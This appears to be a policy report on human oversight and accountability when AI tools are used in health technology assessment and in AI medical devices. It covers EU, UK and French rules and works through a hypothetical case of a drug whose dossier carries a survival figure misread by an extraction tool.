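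The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, whose latest entry dates from June 2026, lists 21 signatories, including the UK, Canada and the United States, but no other ratification. The treaty therefore still needs four more ratifications, followed by a waiting period of just over three months. Even if four states ratified in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027.

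The convention may add little for drug companies in the EU. States can choose how to address private firms, and the EU has declared that it will do so through the EU AI Act, which probably does not require human oversight of most HTA tools. But Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles directly to private actors. A Norwegian consultancy that prepares dossiers could therefore face broader duties, depending on how Norway puts the principles into law.

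### When oversight shifts the blame

Italy's rule shows a weakness in the accountability argument, because it makes a person responsible without ensuring that the person can detect a mistake. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and found this problem throughout. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checks these policies call for. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift blame to the staff who operate the tools.

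Similarly, Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The pilots made serious errors after the autopilot disconnected, but years of automation had given them little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

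The same could happen in HTA. Suppose a consultancy gives a junior analyst two working days to confirm 5,900 exclusions by an AI screener, which leaves less than ten seconds for each abstract. If an important trial of examplinib is missing, the log will show that the analyst approved its exclusion. The consultancy chose the tool and the timetable, but it can present the mistake as one person's carelessness.

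Green's evidence does not transfer perfectly to HTA. The survey concerns people who assess an algorithm's output as it arrives, such as a judge who sees a risk score before deciding on bail. In HTA, several organisations examine the same dossier over months. A company has a strong commercial reason to find errors that hurt its product but less reason to look for errors in its favour, so its scrutiny protects better against the first kind.

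Green proposes that an agency first justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency should then publish the justification and wait for public review and approval before using the tool. Green does not propose removing people from the decisions. An assessment body could follow this procedure for a tool that rates the quality of trials, but it would be excessive for a program that removes duplicate records. Green is mainly concerned with high-stakes decisions.

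### Would institutional responsibility be enough?

There is a good case for making the institution answer for AI and letting it decide what its staff check. Courts already hold the institution responsible. In *Servier*, the judges criticised individual officials, but NICE had to reconsider. Institutions also control the budget, the choice of tool and the time available for checking, so they can fix the causes of errors that an analyst can only try to catch.

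An institution can still assign responsibility to a senior person. NICE proposed, in wording issued for consultation, that the director of its Centre for Health Technology Evaluation have overall responsibility for the quality of models developed in the director's areas. NICE relied partly on stakeholders to test the models' reliability. The director would answer for the system of checks and have the authority to change it, but would not check every formula.

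Laux also relies on institutions, but keeps human overseers and designs the system on the assumption that they will sometimes fail. Laux draws six principles from the way democracies limit the power of officials, and intends them mainly for public bodies. The table shows how an assessment body might apply them.

| Laux's principle | Possible arrangement in HTA |
|---|---|
| Justification | The body explains why it uses the tool and why it expects the oversight to work |
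| Periodical mandates | Overseers serve for a fixed period, and the body regularly reconsiders its approval of the tool |
| Collective decisions | Two people decide whether to exclude a pivotal trial |
| Limited competence of institutions | The team that bought the tool does not also audit it |
| Justiciability and accountability | Companies and patient groups can challenge AI-assisted judgements on appeal |
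| Transparency | The body publishes where it used AI and how often reviewers overruled it |

These arrangements would make it harder to blame one analyst, since several people would share the decisions and the assessment body would have to defend the design. They would also take time, and a small body may not have enough staff to have different people buy, use and audit a tool.

Institutional responsibility is not enough if nobody in the institution can explain the result. NICE was fully responsible for its decision on strontium ranelate, yet the Court of Appeal could not tell why it had rejected the subgroup analysis. Similarly, an assessment body that used an opaque tool to estimate examplinib's benefit could accept responsibility for the estimate and still be unable to explain it.

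It also depends on someone noticing the error, which is unlikely when a tool has wrongly excluded a little-known trial. The legal consequences are fairly mild too, since a court will usually just order a new decision. Patients may wait months for it. Liability for faulty tools might add a financial incentive, but harm from a missing study is hard to prove.

For these reasons, institutional responsibility could replace step-by-step review only where the institution can reconstruct what the tool did. Suppose a tool screens 6,000 records for examplinib, and the assessors test it on a sample and keep a log of every exclusion. If a company asks why a particular trial is missing, an assessor can find the entry, read the paper, restore it and rerun the analysis. The institution can answer for that exclusion even though nobody checked it at the time. If a tool produces only an estimate of the drug's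 benefit, with no record of how it was calculated, a person would have to redo the work before the institution could defend the estimate.

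## How do duties divide between assessment bodies, manufacturers and tool makers?

The manufacturer of the medicine has most of the duties, and it cannot transfer them to the consultancy that prepares its evidence or to the AI tool provider. The assessment body is responsible for its own conclusions, but few published rules cover how it uses AI to reach them. The tool provider has the fewest duties. Unless its tool is high-risk under the EU AI Act, most of its duties to the others depend on its contracts.

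Suppose the company that makes examplinib hires a consultancy to review the literature. The consultancy rents a data extraction tool from a software firm, and the tool runs on a language model that the firm rents from a larger supplier. The main duties are below.

| Organisation | Duty | Source | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | Design a high-risk tool so that people can oversee it | EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest, but probably not for most HTA tools |
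| Tool provider | Publish test results and known limitations | RAISE guidance | No |
| Health technology developer | Submit complete evidence that assessors can verify | EU HTA Regulation | Yes |
| Health technology developer | Keep people involved and declare the use of AI | NICE's position statement; EU General Principles | No |
| Consultancy | Carry out the review as agreed | Contract with the developer | Yes, between the parties |
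| Consultancy | Oversee and report its use of AI | RAISE guidance | Only if a contract or publisher requires it |
| Assessment body | Follow a fair procedure and give reasons | Public law | Yes |
| Assessment body | Control its own use of AI | Statements of intent and internal policies | Outsiders can seldom enforce them |
| All four | Support AI literacy among staff | EU AI Act, where it applies | Yes |

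The consultancy does most of the work with the tool but has few duties of its own, because HTA rules mainly address whoever submits the evidence. NICE comes closest to including consultancies. In paragraph 8 of its position statement, it asks both the submitting organisation and the authors to declare any use of AI. A consultant who is an author of the examplinib review would therefore share that task, but not the company's accountability for the content.

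NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025), an advisory document on economic models, states more explicitly that a company that uses AI does not transfer its accountability to the tool maker or the assessment body. If NICE's reviewers miss an error in examplinib's model, the company is still accountable for having submitted it. Likewise, an assessment body that uses AI to evaluate a submission remains responsible for its final decision.

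### When one organisation takes on another's role

A drug company that builds its own extraction tool and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer under the EU AI Act. The same applies if it pays a software firm to build the tool, because the Act's definition of a provider, in Osborne Clarke's copy, includes an organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The extra role adds few duties as long as the tool is not high-risk. A bigger practical consequence is that a company that builds its own tool has no supplier to claim against if the tool fails.

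Free and open-source tools are mostly outside the Act. When a university releases a screening tool under an open-source licence, the Act applies only if the tool is high-risk or falls under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency. The company that uses the tool in a dossier still has all its duties under HTA law.

Roles can also change after a tool is on the market. Article 25 of the Act, headed "Responsibilities along the AI value chain" in the European Commission's *Article 25* (2026), makes an organisation the provider of a high-risk system if it:

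- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the obligations differently;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of any other AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A consultancy that adapts an extraction tool to read lung cancer trials does none of these things. But if a public insurer takes a general-purpose assistant that is not classed as high-risk and sets it up to recommend whether individual patients should get examplinib, it changes the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then meet the design requirements for human oversight as well as the duties of a deployer.

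The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. It must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An insurer should therefore read the assistant's terms before adapting the tool, because one sentence in them could leave the insurer with a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

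The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Training a model further on an insurer's own past decisions might count as a substantial modification. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on such modifications and on responsibilities along the supply chain in mid-2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank.

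### What the supplier of the underlying model must pass on

When a firm builds a high-risk tool on someone else's language model, Article 25 requires the firm and the model's supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, and both sides can still protect trade secrets.

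The firm behind a tool for individual funding requests could therefore insist on learning how the model fails and when it will change. The firm behind examplinib's extraction tool could not rely on this rule, because its tool is probably not high-risk. The Act has separate rules for companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 25 gives neither this firm nor the consultancy a right to notice of an update, so they have to negotiate one.

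### What RAISE asks of each role

RAISE, the guidance on responsible AI in evidence reviews, covers the organisations that legislation largely leaves out. Thomas and Hair set out its recommendations by role in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* and note that one organisation may have several roles. People who write a review remain ultimately responsible for it and should report their use of AI. Organisations that produce reviews should include standards for AI in their policies and monitor its use. Tool developers should be open about when the AI works best, its limitations and their own interests, and should keep monitoring it.

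In the examplinib case, the consultancy's analysts have the first of these roles and the consultancy itself has the second. An assessment body that writes its own literature reviews has both roles. If it also builds a screening tool, it should meet the expectations for developers too.

Cochrane and three partner organisations have turned the guidance into a policy for authors who publish with them. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes authors accountable for the decision to use AI and its effect on the review. Authors must also declare any financial interest in the tool. None of the main HTA rules on AI clearly requires this of a company. Under the statement, tool developers should publish how their tools work, full test results, and the tools' strengths, limitations and possible biases.

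This policy does not bind consultancies that write reviews for dossiers, but it may have influenced rules that matter more to them. The EU General Principles on AI, adopted nine months later, use very similar wording on accountability, call for almost the same details about each tool, and make the same exception for spelling and grammar.

The request that developers publish their tests is the hardest to enforce. Kitchenham (2026), in *GUEST*, a set of guidelines for reviews in software engineering, points out that publication may conflict with a toolmaker's commercial interests. Published results can also mislead. Most records are irrelevant, so a tool can score high accuracy by rejecting nearly everything, and a vendor can truthfully advertise that accuracy even if the tool misses too many relevant studies to be usable. In one evaluation of language models on 9,695 articles, the most accurate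 model missed 63.3% of the relevant studies, while the model that did best on a measure that penalises missed studies more heavily missed 5.8%.

Toolmakers can also use RAISE to explain what their customers must do. Nested Knowledge sells review software, and its guide, *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, tells users of its extraction tool either to verify every output or to show within their own review that the tool performs adequately. This is a fair reading of RAISE, and it makes the customer responsible for the checking.

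### What a contract can add

A contract can make non-binding guidance enforceable between its parties. The company that makes examplinib could require its consultancy to follow RAISE, and could refuse to pay for a review that did not. But a clause that said only "comply with RAISE" would invite disputes. Kitchenham could not act on some recommendations because it was unclear what they required, and Thomas and Hair acknowledge that reviewers have not agreed on what level of performance is good enough.

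Specific terms would work better. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz list what reviewers should find out before accepting a tool, including whether its performance can change over time and whether the supplier will train its models on uploaded content. They advise reviewers to consider not proceeding if nobody can audit the outputs or the developer does not answer questions. One of the sample licence terms in their training session lets the supplier "use and otherwise exploit" anything a user submits. A consultancy that handles a company's confidential data could not safely accept that term.

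For an HTA review, the contract with the tool provider should at least:

- fix the version of the underlying model for the length of the project, or require notice before it changes;
- give the consultancy a log that links each output to a model version and prompt;
- bar the supplier from training on the uploaded material;
- allow assessors to inspect or run the tool in confidence if they question a result;
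- state who pays to redo the work after a fault.

The company needs matching terms in its contract with the consultancy. Otherwise the consultancy might hold the logs but not have to hand them over when an assessor asks the company for them. A small consultancy may have little power to change a large supplier's standard terms. If the supplier refuses to keep the tool on one version, the consultancy can retest it before each batch of papers or choose another tool.

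### What rules do assessment bodies set for themselves?

NICE has published commitments about its own use of AI, but not detailed rules. In its statement of intent, NICE (2024) commits to ensuring transparency and accountability, monitoring the performance of its tools and training its staff. NICE describes the statement as a flexible framework and not "a rigid workplan". The commitments on internal use do not mention human oversight, although NICE had made it a central principle for companies three months earlier.

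NICE has more detailed internal rules. In its 2026/27 delivery plan, it reports that it issued policies and guidance on safe AI use during 2025/26. It plans to give all staff generative AI tools and core training, has named a senior executive for each strand of its AI work, and will report on progress every year. These policies can bind NICE's employees, but a company cannot tell from the plan whether a person must check an AI-written summary of its evidence.

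NICE counts external assessment groups, the university groups that review dossiers for it, as submitting organisations. They should therefore declare and justify their use of AI, just as companies should. In its position statement, NICE does not ask the same of its own analysts or committees.

Other agencies have published little more. In *From Policy to Practice*, the consultants Perrault, Khiat and Tunstall reviewed the public documents of NICE, France's Haute Autorité de santé, Canada's Drug Agency and the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. All four had made strategic commitments on AI, but none had published an operational framework for governing it in HTA reviews. The consultants also found no enforcement mechanisms, staffing requirements or standards for validating AI-assisted outputs. Their review would have missed unpublished policies like NICE's.

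The methods framework that NICE plans to finish by March 2027 may close part of this gap. NICE is developing it with its own teams and committees and with outside experts, and says the general principles will apply to all uses of AI. If that includes NICE's own reviews, companies and assessors in England would share a set of published expectations for the first time. Germany's IQWiG also has some involvement in common standards, since one of its information specialists, Claudia Lenkewitz, helped write RAISE.

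### Checking an AI-assisted submission

The assessment body also has to judge evidence that companies produced with AI. NICE's best practice principles recommend extra quality checks, which the assessment body or an independent organisation could carry out. These include auditing AI outputs, reviewing the model's documentation and confirming that the company handled data properly. NICE also recommends training for committee members and external assessment groups, and access to data scientists.

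The company can make the assessors' work easier. Under the principles, its audit log should include data sources it considered and later excluded, so that an assessor can ask why a trial was left out. If the tool is proprietary, the company should, where feasible, provide a containerised version (a packaged copy that runs on another computer). While the methods are still new, it should also consider submitting a conventional economic model alongside the AI-assisted one. That would help the assessors but give them two models to review, and NICE advises assessment bodies to plan for the extra work.

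Assessors do not have to repeat everything the company did, and seldom have time to. The best use of a few hours is probably to check the figures that most affect the result against the original papers. For examplinib, a mistake in the survival results could change the recommendation, but a mistake in the number of patients with mild headaches almost certainly would not.

### Should companies face stricter rules than assessors?

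There are good reasons to ask more of companies than of assessment bodies. A company earns money from a favourable result and chooses which tool to use, and only the company and its contractors know what the tool did. Without a declaration, assessors might not know there was anything to check. The assessment body has no product to sell, and public law already requires it to act fairly and explain its decision. Detailed rules on its tools might also go out of date within months, and a small agency could spend more time documenting a summary than it saved by generating it with AI.

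The opposing case begins with the fact that an assessor's mistake may go straight into the final report, while a company's mistake still has to get past the assessors. In an EU joint clinical assessment, the company cannot comment on the results. Public law offers limited protection if nobody outside the agency knows that AI contributed to a judgement, because a company cannot challenge a use of AI it does not know about. Assessment bodies also have their own reasons to work faster. NICE aims to halve the staff time needed for each piece of guidance by 2030, and its laboratory has suggested exploring generative AI in live committee meetings.

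Much of the advice in this field gives agencies the job of writing the rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Health Technology Assessment*, a landscape review by Yosef, Merchant and colleagues at NICE, reports calls for developers to be transparent and monitor their tools, and for agencies and regulators to produce guidance and governance frameworks and set expectations for documentation.

The arguments for stricter rules on companies justify asking them for more evidence about their tools, but they do not excuse assessment bodies from disclosing their own use of AI. An assessment body could state in each report which AI tools it used, for which tasks, and who checked the output. This would take a paragraph, and external assessment groups are already supposed to do it. NICE's laboratory makes a similar recommendation in its principles, that both submitting organisations and HTA organisations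 report which tasks AI assisted and where people were involved.

### One wrong survival figure

In March, examplinib's consultancy tests the extraction tool on ten papers and finds no serious errors. In April, the supplier of the underlying language model replaces it with a new version, and nobody tells the consultancy. In May, the consultancy uses the tool to extract data from a trial of a rival drug. Patients in that trial lived for a median of 16 months, and their cancer stayed under control for a median of 11 months. The tool records 11 months as median survival. Median survival with examplinib is 18 months, so its apparent advantage grows from two months to seven.

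The model supplier and the software firm probably had no duty under Article 25 to announce the update, because the extraction tool is not high-risk. Under RAISE, toolmakers should monitor their systems and be open about limitations, but RAISE is not binding. If the software firm had promised the consultancy a fixed version or advance notice, it broke its contract. If the firm's terms allowed updates without notice, it may have acted lawfully.

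The consultancy had tested a version of the extraction tool that it was no longer using. It also checked only a random 40 of the 400 extracted figures against the papers, so it had a 10% chance of checking the one that was wrong. Rerunning a few of the March test papers before the May batch might have revealed that the tool had changed. If the consultancy had promised to check every figure, it broke its contract. If it had promised only to use reasonable care, the company would have to show that checking one figure in ten was too little.

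The company submitted a dossier containing a wrong figure. The EU HTA Regulation makes it responsible for the dossier, even though the error came from its supplier's supplier. Its AI declaration also wrongly names the March version of the model. The Commission's initial check is unlikely to detect either error because the dossier looks complete.

The assessor and co-assessor had a binding duty to produce work of the highest quality. The dossier included the trial paper, and comparing the figure with it would have exposed the mistake. But the Regulation does not require them to recheck every number, so missing this one is not clearly a breach. The company then had seven days to point out factual errors in the draft report, but it again missed the mistake, which was in its favour.

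The Coordination Group endorses the report, and the Commission publishes it with the dossier. Some national bodies may rely on the seven-month advantage when they negotiate a price. The maker of the rival drug is most likely to notice an error in that figure, because it knows how long patients in its own trial lived.

Correcting the figure is the most useful remedy, and it is easier than getting money back. The rival's maker can send the trial paper to the assessors and to national bodies, which are free to reach their own conclusions on added value.

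| Who loses | Possible remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurer that overpaid for examplinib | Reassess the drug and renegotiate its price | Recovering money it has already spent |
| Maker of the rival drug | Ask for a correction or challenge the national decision | A court will usually order a new decision and not compensation |
| Company that makes examplinib | Claim against the consultancy for the cost of corrections | Limits on liability in the contract, and the company's own failure to check |
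| Consultancy | Claim against the software firm | Terms that allow updates without notice |
| Patient who received a less suitable drug | Claim for injury | Proving that the wrong figure caused the harm |

The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which starts to apply in December 2026, is a doubtful basis for the insurer's claim or the rival's. Product liability law mainly covers injury to people and damage to property, and these two organisations have lost only money. An injured patient's loss would fit the law better, but the patient would need to trace it from the extraction tool through the dossier, the joint report, a national decision and a doctor's choice of treatment. Examplinib still has the longer median survival, so the patient might also struggle to show that the rival drug would have been better.

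## What changes when the technology being assessed is itself AI?

When the technology is an AI medical device, EU law will usually require human oversight from 2 August 2028. The maker must design the device so that people can oversee it, and the hospital must assign competent people to oversee it. The assessment body judges how the device affects patients and costs in practice. These effects depend heavily on how much of the device's output a clinician reviews. The assessment body does not certify that the maker or the hospital has complied with the law.

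These duties do not cover AI that the company uses to prepare its dossier.

### Who provides the oversight

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) applies EU law to a tool that checks MRI scans for prostate cancer. If the tool finds with high confidence that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis, and radiologists read the remaining scans. The tool is in the highest risk class under the EU's Medical Device Regulation and is high-risk under the EU AI Act.

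| Organisation | Role in overseeing the prostate tool |
|---|---|
| Maker (the Act's provider) | Designs the tool so that radiologists can understand, question and overrule its output |
| Hospital (the Act's deployer) | Assigns trained staff with the authority to overrule the tool, monitors it and reports risks |
| Assessment body | Judges whether the tool, used in this way, improves care enough to justify its cost |

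The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), which represents national regulators, warns that a "deployer" under the AI Act is not the same as a "user" under device law. The radiologist who reads the scans is a user, but the hospital normally has the deployer's duty to staff the oversight. Telling radiologists to be careful does not meet that duty if they have no time to check.

Device law contains little on human oversight. Shojaei and colleagues sorted the duties that apply after a device goes on sale into ten groups, and found that those on human oversight came almost entirely from the AI Act. Other duties come only from device law, such as the requirement that makers report a significant rise in incidents that are not serious individually. If the prostate tool caused more and more patients to need a repeat scan, its maker might have to report the trend even if no patient was seriously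 harmed.

Shojaei and colleagues also found that official guidance on oversight remains limited. This matters most for the scans that no radiologist reads. A hospital could try to oversee them by auditing a sample, but it has little guidance on how large the sample should be.

### How device law and the AI Act combine

Both laws apply at once. Most AI devices fall into the AI Act's high-risk class through its route for regulated products and their safety components, according to *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing. This is because most need a check by a notified body, an organisation that national authorities approve for this work. The exceptions are mainly low-risk devices that makers may certify themselves.

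The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A feature that only makes a scanner more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger someone. The change makes little difference to the maker of the prostate tool, because the software is itself the medical device.

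The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules for devices by a year. The exemption for systems already on the market covers every copy of the same type and model. If the maker sells the first copy of the prostate tool in 2027 and the design stays much the same, a copy sold to a private hospital in 2029 does not have to meet Article 14. The 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems may cover tools for public hospitals, if those hospitals count as public authorities.

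A more important amendment lets the European Commission limit how parts of the Act apply to devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which requirements it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. It can limit Article 14, which covers design, but not Article 26, which covers the hospital's staffing. Based on the analysis by Shojaei and colleagues, the Commission would struggle to justify removing Article 14 altogether, since device law has no full equivalent.

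### What device-law reform may change

A separate reform, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 as COM(2025) 1023, could go further. Its full title, given in *Medical devices* (2026), includes a change to the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act applies in full to high-risk AI in products under Section A of that list, which currently includes medical devices. For products under Section B, it leaves most requirements to the law on that product. Taylor Wessing expects the proposal to make device law the main framework, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

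The European Parliament had already tried to move devices to Section B during negotiations on the July amendments, but the member states prevailed. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* calls the device reform "the critical vehicle" for the industry's remaining concerns.

Governments now seem more receptive to easing AI rules for medical devices. The Council of the European Union's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that several member states supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices, though some wanted more specific AI rules in device law. The member states agreed a negotiating position on 8 December 2026 that includes simpler rules for AI devices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public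 health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee has approved its own version, but negotiations cannot start until the full Parliament has a position.

TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' position would lower safety requirements for AI. Its members have a commercial interest in independent testing, but the risk to human oversight is real. If devices moved to Section B, Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to them directly, and the effect would depend on what lawmakers put into device law instead.

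The July amendments moved machinery to Section B and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Those requirements include the design duty in Article 14 but not the duties in Article 26. If lawmakers did the same for medical devices, the maker of the prostate tool would still have to make oversight possible, but the hospital would lose its specific EU duty to assign competent people to oversee the tool. National health law and professional standards might fill that gap to differing degrees.

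### Why oversight changes the result of an assessment

A device's accuracy in a laboratory test does not show how well it works with a clinician, because the clinician may catch its mistakes, accept them, or overrule it when it is right. Hospitals can also use the same tool in three ways, according to a report by Hill and colleagues for NICE's Decision Support Unit, an academic group that advises on methods. A clinician can review every output, a clinician can supervise periodically, or the tool can work largely alone and refer only defined cases. Each has different risks and effects on staff time.

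The following example compares these arrangements for 1,000 prostate scans, of which 200 show significant cancer. All the figures are invented, except that the tool clears 12.5% of scans without a radiologist, which matches a workload reduction that Shojaei and colleagues cite. The assumptions are:

- a radiologist's reading costs £40 per scan, with or without the tool;
- the tool costs £6 per scan;
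- monitoring costs £1 per scan if radiologists review everything, £3 if they review some scans and £5 if they review none;
- each unnecessary biopsy costs £500.

| Arrangement | Reading | Tool and monitoring | Unnecessary biopsies | Total cost | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without AI | £40,000 | £0 | 120 (£60,000) | £100,000 | 20 |
| AI, every scan reviewed | £40,000 | £7,000 | 110 (£55,000) | £102,000 | 14 |
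| AI, 875 scans reviewed | £35,000 | £9,000 | 110 (£55,000) | £99,000 | 16 |
| AI, no scans reviewed | £0 | £11,000 | 200 (£100,000) | £111,000 | 24 |

On these figures, partial review is cheaper than a radiologist alone and misses four fewer cancers. Reviewing every scan costs another £3,000 and finds two more cancers, or £1,500 per extra cancer found. Removing the radiologist saves £40,000 in reading costs, so it would rank first in an assessment that counted only staff time, but it is the most expensive option overall because it leads to so many unnecessary biopsies.

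The ranking could easily change. If the tool's output made each reading take 10% longer, partial review would cost £102,500 and no longer save money. The saving also assumes that the hospital can use the radiologists' freed time. If it pays them the same and they do no extra work, partial review costs £104,000. Hill and colleagues warn that higher productivity may not turn into savings. A full assessment would also have to value the health lost when a cancer is missed, which this example leaves out.

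Clinicians' behaviour can also change the number of missed cancers. A study that runs the software on old scans cannot show whether radiologists trust it too much after six months. Hill and colleagues therefore want evidence from realistic clinical use, and list loss of skill among the risks. They also note that when AI replaced human readers in breast screening, gains in one part of the service came with extra work or harm elsewhere.

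### What the Decision Support Unit asked NICE to do

Hill and colleagues' report concerns frontier AI, meaning AI whose effects depend strongly on how a hospital sets it up and which keeps changing after it goes into use. Their example is an assistant inside a patient record system. One hospital might require a doctor to approve everything the assistant writes, while another lets it trigger the next step in a patient's care. A trial in the first hospital would be weak evidence of how the assistant performs in the second, even though both bought the same product.

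They make 12 recommendations. The most relevant to oversight are that NICE should:

- require a precise description of the system in use, including the clinician's role;
- tie its guidance to a particular version, set-up and use, and decide in advance which changes would trigger a review;
- ask the company how it will test and announce updates;
- include the cost of monitoring and assurance over the product's life.

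Under the second of these, a positive recommendation for using the prostate tool with every scan reviewed would not automatically cover a hospital that stopped reviewing the clear scans. This is sensible because, in the example above, stopping those reviews changes both the cost and the number of missed cancers.

Hill and colleagues consider it highly feasible in the near term to assess the clinician and the software as one intervention. But they put the detailed description of the system, and the plans for managing updates, in their least feasible group. NICE could therefore adopt joint assessment quickly and still lack the information to do it well. Manufacturers may also lack that information if their product runs on another company's model.

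The report also proposes that companies complete a short checklist of the regulatory and safety arrangements they already have. NICE would use it to judge whether the evidence applies to the NHS and whether hospitals could use the product safely, while other bodies would check legal compliance. NICE commissioned the report but does not have to follow it.

Some clinicians already use general-purpose AI tools without their employer's approval, so the realistic alternative to a supervised product may be unsupervised use rather than care without AI. Hill and colleagues suggest that guidance could set conditions for introducing a tool, such as training, approved uses and local audits. That would give NICE some influence over human oversight without making it a regulator.

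### Two NICE evaluations

In 2023, NICE assessed AI software that checks chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer in people referred by their GP. NICE found too little evidence to recommend it. Centres already using the software could continue, but only as part of a proper evaluation and alongside clinician review.

The main gap in the evidence also concerned clinician review. NICE needed to know whether clinicians did better with the software than without it, but its reviewers found no eligible study in this group of patients. Studies of the software's accuracy on its own could not show whether it helped clinicians. Requiring clinician review made continued use safer, but did not show that the software and review together were worth paying for.

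NICE reached a more favourable conclusion in January 2025 on four tools that help to detect fractures in urgent care. The NHS can use them while it collects more evidence, on the understanding that a health professional looks at every X-ray. The recommendation therefore does not support a hospital sending patients home based on the software's results alone. If the tools later prove reliable enough to clear some X-rays by themselves, NICE would need to assess that as a new use, with different staff costs and risks.

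### France's "human guarantee"

France already has a statute on medical AI, Article L. 4001-3 of its Public Health Code. The 2021 bioethics law introduced this article, which is widely known as the "human guarantee" (*garantie humaine*). It applies to medical devices whose algorithms have learned from large amounts of data, when a health professional uses one for prevention, diagnosis or treatment.

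Professionals must make sure the patient knows about the use of the device and, where relevant, about the resulting interpretation. They must have access to the patient data that the device used and to its results. The designers must make sure users can understand how the device works.

The article requires less than its name suggests. It gives professionals what they need to question a result, but does not expressly require them to check each one or give them the power to stop the system. For the prostate tool, a French hospital would have to inform the patient and let the radiologist see the scan and the output, but the article does not clearly prohibit the tool from clearing the scan before the radiologist sees it. If Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act still apply to devices in 2028, they will add more specific duties on design and staffing.

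Under the article, the health minister must seek opinions from the French assessment body (the Haute Autorité de santé, HAS) and the data protection authority before issuing an order specifying which devices the article covers and how professionals may use them.

In its own assessments, HAS treats these matters as questions of evidence. Since 2020, it has had a 42-item form for companies seeking reimbursement for devices based on machine learning. The form covers the device's purpose, the data behind it, how the model was trained and tested, and how far users can understand its results. The answers help HAS's medical device committee interpret the clinical evidence, but a completed form does not certify that the company or the hospital obeys the law. The committee reviews only part of the market, because French hospitals generally buy software for professionals, such as the prostate tool,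 from their own budgets without a reimbursement decision.

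## Does human oversight make assessments less biased?

Human oversight can make an assessment less biased, but not reliably. In experiments on hiring, lending and medical diagnosis, people often followed biased or wrong recommendations, and some added biases of their own. None of these experiments involved HTA reviewers, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to them.

In its position statement, NICE lists algorithmic bias among the risks of AI and asks companies to report concerns about it, but does not define the term. Bias has at least three meanings in HTA, and a reviewer needs different information to detect each kind.

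### Three kinds of bias

**Statistical bias** is error that pushes an estimate in one direction. If a tool tends to read survival figures too high, the drug looks better than it is, and adding more studies does not solve the problem. Random misreadings instead make the estimate less precise.

AI can introduce statistical bias through the studies it selects. Suppose six equally large trials of examplinib found survival gains of 5, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 0 months, an average of 2.5 months. A screening tool drops the last two because their abstracts, which report weak results, do not resemble the ones it learned from. The average rises to 3.5 months. A reviewer who reads only the four remaining papers will find nothing wrong with them. To detect the bias, the reviewer needs the list of excluded studies and an independent source, such as a trial registry, to compare it with.

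An average can hide **unequal performance or treatment across patient groups**. Suppose a language model reads hospital notes to find out whose cancer has progressed. It is right for 95% of the 900 patients who speak the hospital's main language, but for only 70% of the 100 who needed an interpreter. Its overall accuracy is still 92.5%. If most of the errors are missed progressions, examplinib will seem to work better in the smaller group than it does. A reviewer needs the accuracy for each group and the number of patients in it. AI can also lead to unequal treatment without any factual error, for example if a summary omits the results for older patients and the committee applies the average to them.

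Checking one record at a time would probably not reveal such a pattern. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for effective oversight, uses the example of a tool that rates job interviews. The overseer's separate goals are to assess whether the rating suits each applicant, whether the tool works properly for groups, and whether its output is discriminatory.

**Selective choice by an interested party** comes from the person using the tool. The company could ask a language model to build examplinib's economic model from five differently worded prompts, get estimates between £29,000 and £38,000 per QALY, and submit only the lowest. Each version might rest on defensible assumptions and contain no coding errors. Companies could do this long before AI, but AI makes it much cheaper to produce many analyses to choose from.

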